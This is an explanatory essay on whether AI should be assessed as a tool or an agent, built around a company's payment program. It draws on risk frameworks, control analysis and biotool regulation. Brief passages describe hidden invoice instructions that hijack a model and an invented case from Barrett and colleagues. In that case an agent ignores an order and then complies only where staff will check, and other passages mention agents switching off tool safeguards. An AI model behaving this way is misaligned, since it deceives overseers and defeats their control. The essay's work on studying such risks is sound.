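This is a good argument about how to train an AI, but a weaker one about how to use it afterwards. AlphaGo learned by acting inside a game, but a member of the DeepMind team placed its stones on the board in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Drexler points out more generally that developers routinely separate learning from use. A company could therefore buy an AI that had practised on millions of simulated payments and still only let it advise the clerk. Separating learning from use is harder when the task requires experiments, as when an intruder learns about a network by trying to log in.

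### Drexler's alternative

Drexler questioned whether anyone would need a single, all-purpose agent. He proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with limited tasks, resources and time. In his example, a superb translator needs to know a great deal about the world, but its job ends when it has translated the text. If one of these services develops new ones, the collection could eventually do anything an all-purpose agent could.

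Drexler described how such a collection of services might design a machine. One part discusses the requirements with the client, and another turns them into a technical specification. Others propose designs and test them in simulation, and people choose among the results. No part has the job of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Drexler argued that a service would be less efficient if it spent time on anything outside its task, so developers would tend to remove such behaviour.

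He also answered arguments like Gwern's. He agreed that competition would give AI direct control of fast, tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles and trading shares. But he argued that strategic decisions usually leave time to think, and that an AI that can make an excellent decision can instead offer a person several excellent options. In the company, the AI model might choose when to pay each invoice, while the directors set the budget and the daily cap. That division would prevent only some disasters. Knight Capital's losses came from millions of individual trades that no one would have called strategic.

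Drexler acknowledged that a collection of limited services could be unsafe. Criminals could use the services, and somebody could use them to build a dangerous agent. He also warned that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and wrote that there is "no bright line" between agents and other systems.

The company could run into this with three small services, each with a narrow and sensible task. One finds unpaid invoices, another pays them, and a third requests a higher daily cap whenever the cap blocks a payment. If fake invoices start to arrive and the bank approves the requests automatically, the services will keep raising the cap until they have paid all of them. The system gains more and more authority, although nobody gave any part of it that goal.

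AI in late 2026 partly matches what Drexler expected. In the protein-design experiments, specialised programs performed limited tasks. He also expected developers to get broad ability mainly by combining specialised parts, but in those experiments a single general-purpose model chose which programs to use and how to use them.

### How the 2012 prediction turned out

At first, Karnofsky's prediction looked accurate. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answered questions and left people to act on the answers. The following April, participants in a forum discussion titled *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* compared his forecast with Gwern's. One credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in such systems, but thought Gwern's forecast was proving more accurate because developers were already turning them into agents as fast as they could.

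That judgement has held up. Claude Code edits files and runs commands, and other agents operate a web browser or a whole computer. By February 2026, tools that act on the world made up most of the downloads in Stein's study. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 AI specialists from 13 countries, reports that the use of agents has risen sharply since 2025, but that doubts about their reliability and security are holding back adoption. Many people still use AI only to get answers, but the most advanced products no longer default to giving advice.

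Karnofsky's claim that programmers could separate planning from acting was more accurate. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or edit files in Claude Code, depending on the software around it.

But he expected the separation to make the AI's reasoning easy to inspect, and that has not happened. His program contains a step that scores each action, which a programmer could examine, but a language model has no such line of code because its abilities come from training. Many models now write out their reasoning, but it doesn't always match what determined the answer. The clerk can stop the AI model from paying a bill, but may therefore not be able to find out why it recommended the payment.

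Many current products are neither tools nor agents in Karnofsky's sense. A user can turn Claude Code from something close to a tool into something close to an agent by letting it act without asking for approval.

### Measuring several things at once

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) can describe such in-between cases. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from one for self-driving cars:

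| Level | What the system does without help |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; it acts only as its principal dictates |
| 1 | A single task |
| 2 | Several tasks, with the principal ready to take over at any time |
| 3 | Most tasks, but the principal supplies the critical decisions |
| 4 | Every task in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them |
| 5 | Every task, with no oversight |

They do not consider level 5 desirable unless the system's effects are completely contained, its aims reliably match what people want, and its abilities are very limited.

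Goal complexity also runs from 0 to 5. A level 1 system pursues one simple goal directly. A level 3 system can break a complex goal into smaller ones, and a level 4 system can balance and order many goals. A level 5 system can also set its own goals and interpret vague instructions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring goal complexity roughly by the length of the plans a system can complete, compared with the effort the same tasks take people.

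They did not rate anything like the payment program, but their levels suggest approximate ratings for it:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment program alone | 0 | 3 | 0 or 1 | One task |
| AI model that advises the clerk | 2 | 2 | 3 or 4 | Wide |
| AI model directing the program, with the clerk deciding unusual cases | 3 | 3 | 3 or 4 | Wide planning, one kind of action |
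| The same, with nobody checking | 5 | 3 | 3 or 4 | Wide planning, one kind of action |

The payment program is a tool in the everyday sense, and the AI model that advises the clerk is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Connecting them produces an agent, because the connection serves the same function as the last line in Karnofsky's program. The directed system gets its efficacy from the payment program and its ability to handle complex goals from the model.

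The efficacy ratings are too coarse to reflect some important differences. The payment program rates 3 with or without a $50,000 daily cap, although the cap greatly reduces what a thief can take in a day. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that their ratings might need to account for the speed and scale of a system's actions and whether people can reverse them. Since efficacy depends on a model's tools and surroundings, a rating for "Claude" or "GPT-6" alone would be little help in judging the risk of a particular product.

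The Singapore Consensus uses a simpler scheme with three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one field but has no autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and intelligence, but it would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control because it could only drive. In this scheme, systems with all three properties are the hardest to control.

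This scheme is useful for thinking about loss of control, but it leaves out authority. The payment program rates low on all three properties and can still empty an account. The scheme can also mislead people who apply it only to separate products. A chatbot that waits for questions has generality and intelligence but little autonomy, while a timer that runs a program every Friday has only autonomy. Someone who uses the timer to start the chatbot and sends the chatbot's answers to the payment program has a system with all three properties.

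### Proposals to build less than a full agent

Some researchers want developers to leave out at least one of the three properties. The scheme comes from *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre argues that people can get most of what they want from systems with one or two of the properties, and proposes limits on computing power to prevent developers from building systems with all three. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute with Aguirre, Tallinn and others, also argues for building controllable tools instead of AGI.

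The Singapore Consensus lists a method for limiting each property:

- Developers can limit autonomy by "sandboxing" an agent, which means confining it to an environment where it can change little. (This limits its authority more than its independence.)
- They can limit generality by training a model to lose dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. The model also loses some useful abilities, and people have often been able to restore what it lost.
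- They can limit intelligence by using a weaker model for an easy job. The company does not need one of the world's best models to match invoices to orders.

Each method has a drawback, and the incentives Gwern described discourage developers from using any of them. A company that restricts its AI may lose business to one that doesn't, which is why Aguirre wants limits that apply to every developer. Advocates of narrow AI can reply that most customers want a particular job done and don't need an AI that can also do everything else. This argument is more convincing for protein prediction than for office work, where one general assistant can replace a dozen specialised programs.

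Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would be very intelligent but not an agent. It would try to explain the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without trying to bring anything about. It could be used to supervise agents by estimating, before an agent acted, the probability that the action would cause harm. Software would block the action if that probability was too high.

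At the company, such a system could check every payment before it reached the bank. It would be fast and would not tire, which would avoid some of the problems with human approval. But the company would have to set the threshold for blocking payments carefully. Suppose the system blocks any payment with more than a 1% chance of being fraudulent, and the AI model requests 500 payments that each have a 0.9% chance. All 500 would go through. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is fraudulent is about 99% (1 − 0.991⁵⁰⁰). The company would therefore also need to limit the total risk over a day or a month.

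Tallinn's question applies to this proposal too. His loop requires an AI that can accurately predict the consequences of any action. If thieves copied a Scientist AI, they could ask it which payments the company was least likely to notice and send the answers straight to the payment program. The developers would therefore have to guard it as closely as an agent.

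## How the choice between tool and agent changes a risk assessment

Suppose the company wants a safety assessment before it connects its AI model to the payment program. A manager who asks for an assessment of "the payment tool" will probably send the request to someone who knows accounts software, while one who asks about "the AI agent" will probably send it to someone who tests AI models. Either assessor could work carefully and still miss the main danger, because neither would look at what happens when the model's commands reach the program.

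| What someone assesses | Likely questions | Likely finding | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment program alone | Does it send the right amount to the right account? Does the $1,000 limit work? | It works as designed | The accounts office |
| The AI model alone | How often does it make mistakes or follow hidden instructions? | A fake invoice sometimes fools it, but it cannot move money | The AI company that built it |
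| The directed system | What can the model make the program do, how fast, and who would notice? | One fake invoice could start a run of payments to a thief | The company, its bank and the AI company |

Testing the model alone can't show how much its mistakes will cost, because the same error rate can lead to very different losses. Suppose one invoice in 2,000 contains a hidden instruction that the model will follow. With 400 invoices a month, that happens about once every five months. If the model only advises the clerk, and the clerk spots the mistake, it takes a few minutes to fix. If the model directs the program and the instruction starts a run of payments, the loss is $50,000 under the daily cap, or $320,000 with no cap and a 16-minute response.

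### Two opposite errors

An assessor who checks each part separately can miss a danger that exists only when the parts are connected. For example, the accounts office may approve the program and the AI company may approve the model, while nobody is responsible for the connection between them.

An assessor can also blame a tool for a danger it barely adds to. If a thief could steal just as much through the bank's website, restricting the payment program would hinder the company's work without protecting its money. The headline attributing the Binance theft to AI coding contains a similar mistake.

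The company can avoid both errors by assessing the connected system first and then applying the counterfactual test to each part, comparing the possible loss with and without it. This doesn't require deciding whether the system is a tool or an agent.

The same boundary is hard to draw in surveys of AI risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. One category, weapons and cyberattacks, covered people using AI as a tool to do harm. Another, dangerous capabilities, covered harm that could result from misuse, an AI with the wrong aims or an accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both. If a government assigns the first category to its police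 and the second to its AI regulator, each may expect the other to handle that case.

### Treating an accident as a failure of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way of finding hazards by starting from the whole system. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, developed the theory behind it. While many older methods focus on parts that might break, STPA treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

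Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used the method to study how people might lose control of systems that contain AI. They considered a person controlling a process with an AI inside it, and left out AI controllers and malicious people. The company has to consider both, because its AI model controls the payment program and a thief may be trying to deceive the model. Applying STPA to the company therefore goes further than their paper, but the four steps are the same:

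1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The company could pay a thief, or it could fail to pay its staff. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, such as the program being ready to send money that nobody has matched to an order.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The finance director instructs the AI model, the model commands the program, and the program sends transfers through the bank. Information comes back as bank statements, transfer confirmations and the model's own reports.
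3. **Find the unsafe commands.** A command can be unsafe because someone fails to give it, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time.
4. **Explain how each unsafe command could come about.**

The third step produces a list for each controller. The table gives one example of each kind for the AI model and for the finance director:

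| | AI model's command to pay | Finance director's order to suspend payments |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Staff get no wages on payday | Nobody stops a fraud |
| Given when it does harm | A thief gets paid | A false alarm blocks the wages |
| Wrong time or order | The model pays first and checks the invoice afterwards | The order comes 16 minutes into a theft |
| Wrong duration | A monthly payment continues after the contract ends | Payments restart before anyone finds out how the thief got in |

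Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to cause particular trouble with AI, because an AI may act much faster than the person controlling it.

The fourth step looks for causes, and several of the causes they list apply here. The finance director may have an outdated picture of the system, for example not knowing that somebody has raised the daily cap. The company may depend on the program so heavily that the director hesitates to stop it. Or the warning may never reach the director, who relies on the AI model's own reports.

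In a worked example, Barrett and colleagues imagine an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to find bomb threats in chat messages and orders it to flag every message containing a certain word. The agent learns that this would overwhelm the staff with false alarms, so it ignores the order. The staff notice the missing flags and force the agent to comply, which makes them more likely to overlook a real threat. In another version, the agent works out which messages the staff will check and follows the order only for those. Both cases are invented, so they show what the method can uncover but not how often such things happen.

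STPA ends with requirements that rule out the hazards. The company might require the bank to send transfer records directly to the finance director rather than through the AI model. It might also bar the model from changing the cap. Inspecting the payment program alone would probably not produce either requirement, because both concern connections between parts of the system.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard, and they did not test STPA against rival methods. STPA also gives no probabilities, so the company would still have to decide which hazards matter most. STPA makes the choice of unit explicit, but an analyst still has to decide where the system ends. If the analyst leaves the bank out of the control structure, the analysis will miss both the bank's fraud checks and the chance that they fail.

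The choice can also become outdated. Leveson found that organisations often let safeguards weaken when nothing has gone wrong for a while. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a review whenever someone changes the system. Replacing the company's clerk with an AI model should trigger a review even though nobody has altered the payment program.

### Rules for biological design tools

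In law, the choice between assessing the tool and assessing the agent can determine whether any safety rules apply to a system. Biological design tools are an example. Most are narrow AI models that do jobs such as proposing new proteins or predicting the effect of a genetic change. They help researchers find medicines, but people could misuse some of them, as Urbina's experiment suggested.

In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of AI biological tools' potential for misuse. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 of 57 leading tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning each needs case-by-case review. The other 29 received neither rating. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the International AI Safety Report, reports that 61.5% of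 the high-concern tools were fully open source, and that only 3% of the 375 tools in a wider survey had any safeguards.

A newer count found almost the same share. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 3.2% had documented safeguards. The average hides a large difference:

| | Share with documented safeguards |
|---|---|
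| Most advanced general-purpose language models | 95% |
| All other models in the count | 1.4% |

The count includes any documented safeguard, whether or not it works, and users of a published model can undo some safeguards by training it further. But many of the models without safeguards may not need any. A rule that treated all 1,196 as dangerous would burden a lot of harmless research, most of it at universities.

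The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for AI models on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a general-purpose model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Among biology models whose training computation is known, the largest amount Epoch AI found was about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of that threshold. A model that only designs proteins may not count as general-purpose at any size. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that rules designed for chatbots may do little about these tools. More computation generally makes a chatbot more capable, but it is less clear that the amount of computation predicts what a biological tool can do.

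The code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that those providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider a model's "affordances", or what its circumstances allow it to do. The code lists access to tools, including other AI models, as one of these affordances.

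A company that follows the code therefore can't assess its model as though the model will only ever chat. But the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) states that it applies to providers of models and not to AI systems, although it also asks them to consider the software into which others may build a model. The result is uneven coverage:

| Arrangement | Does the safety chapter apply? |
|---|---|
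| An expert runs a narrow biological tool | No |
| An advanced general-purpose model works alone | Yes |
| The same model operates the biological tool | Yes, to the model's provider but not the tool's |
| A general-purpose model without systemic risk operates the tool | No |

The last two rows matter more now that general-purpose models can operate some of these tools. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* Many chose a suitable tool about 80% of the time when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when they had to work out which tool to use from a realistic scenario. They could operate the two tools in the study, though most did so unreliably. Closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, often refused risky requests, or a filter blocked them.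 The study covers only the first stages of using a tool, but it is evidence that an AI model can replace some of the expertise that has limited who can use these tools.

Safeguards inside each tool would probably not be enough because an agent may ignore them or switch them off, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The brief recommends testing agents and biological tools together, and concludes that no single organisation can manage the risk. The forum's members are AI companies, which benefit if others share the work, but the conclusion is hard to dispute when one organisation builds the model, another builds the tool and a third makes the physical product. The Belfer Center at Harvard similarly traces the risk to the combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing.

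The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues placed most of the responsibility for AI risks on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments and other rule-makers. That fits the large AI companies, which have safety staff, but it fits biological tools less well because a university laboratory that publishes one belongs to neither group.

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, whether a person, a narrow tool or an agent designed it, so this safeguard doesn't depend on how the software is classified. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, Teran (2026) reports the first serious bipartisan US bill to require such checks. The checks will need regular updates because AI can help people disguise what they are ordering.

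### Simplicity as a guide to priorities

Assessors don't have time to examine every combination of models and tools, so they need to know where to start. The intuition that simple tools are safer could help them decide, even if it has exceptions.

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, offer some support for it. They compared types of AI system across nine kinds of harm, including misinformation, loss of skills, harm to relationships, lost jobs and environmental damage. They judged chatbots built on language models to be strongly associated with all nine. They judged task-specific AI, such as a program that predicts protein shapes or the weather, to be partly associated with six and hardly at all with the other three. This makes sense, since a weather program doesn't offer companionship or write students' essays.

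The comparison is Ghosh and colleagues' judgement, not a measurement. It also counts kinds of harm and ignores their size. By that method, a gun would look safer than a chatbot because it does only one kind of harm. The table has no row for biological weapons or cyberattacks, which are among the main reasons people worry about narrow tools. Some of the entries it does have are doubtful. For example, Ghosh and colleagues describe websites whose single task is to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude image, yet their table treats this kind of harm as largely inapplicable to task-specific AI.

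The intuition that simple tools pose little risk is reasonable for most narrow software, which has little authority over anything important, but unreliable for tools that control money, machinery or dangerous materials. Assessors should look at those tools early, however simple they are.

### Catastrophe without an agent

Some people go further and argue that even a catastrophe for all of humanity would not require an AI with aims of its own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that the danger comes from AI systems that combine advanced abilities, the capacity to make and carry out plans, and an understanding of how power would help those plans succeed. Critics of this focus answer that people could supply the planning and the understanding:

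1. Someone builds an AI that is far better than people at, for example, breaking into computers and persuading voters, but that makes no plans of its own.
2. A government agency or another group decides what to do with it, when to act and how to avoid detection.
3. The group uses the AI to gain power that nobody else can take back.

Everyone outside the group would then be as powerless as if the AI had made the plan. Supporters add that this could happen sooner than a takeover by an independent AI, because it requires less of the AI. They point to Stuxnet, a malicious program that the United States and Israel reportedly used to damage Iran's nuclear centrifuges around 2010. The program had no aims, and carried out an attack that people had spent years planning.

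The people and the AI together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, so the argument moves the agent without removing it. That is a reason to assess the directed system. But who does the planning still affects the remedy. If people do it, investigators can look for their messages and purchases, and courts can punish them. One person can also direct only a limited number of AI systems at once. That limit may be high, though, since the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign worked for only a small fraction of the time that Claude did.

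It is hard to deny that a tool without agency can cause a catastrophe, because nuclear weapons have no agency. The third step is more doubtful, because a group would have to defeat all its rivals, who might have similar AI, and keep them defeated. Stuxnet is weak evidence that a group could do this, since it destroyed roughly a thousand centrifuges and Iran's nuclear programme recovered. The argument about timing assumes that AI will have dangerous abilities well before it can plan. That argument is also weaker now, because AI models did much of the planning in the intrusions of 2026.

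Expert opinion gives reason to worry about both routes. The panel in the study by Saeri and colleagues ranked dangerous capabilities among the five most severe risks, along with weapons and cyberattacks. It estimated that each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. These figures are averages of personal estimates, and "catastrophe" included any financial loss above $100 billion, which is far less severe than the end of human control.

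### How the label affects blame

The words "tool" and "agent" can also change whom people hold responsible. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues gave people different accounts of how an artist had made a picture with AI. Some accounts described the AI as a tool, and others as an agent. The agent wording led people to see the AI as more like a person. They then held the artist less responsible for the picture and the technology's developers more responsible.

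If the same thing happens after a theft, a company that calls its software an "agent" may find it easier to blame the AI developer, even if the company's own manager removed the daily cap. But the experiment involved a picture, which is very different from a theft, and it did not test whether the word "tool" or "agent" makes a system seem more dangerous.

Blame can also fall on whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Ghosh and colleagues apply the idea to people who follow a chatbot's bad advice. At the company, the clerk is the most exposed to blame, having approved each fake cleaning payment.
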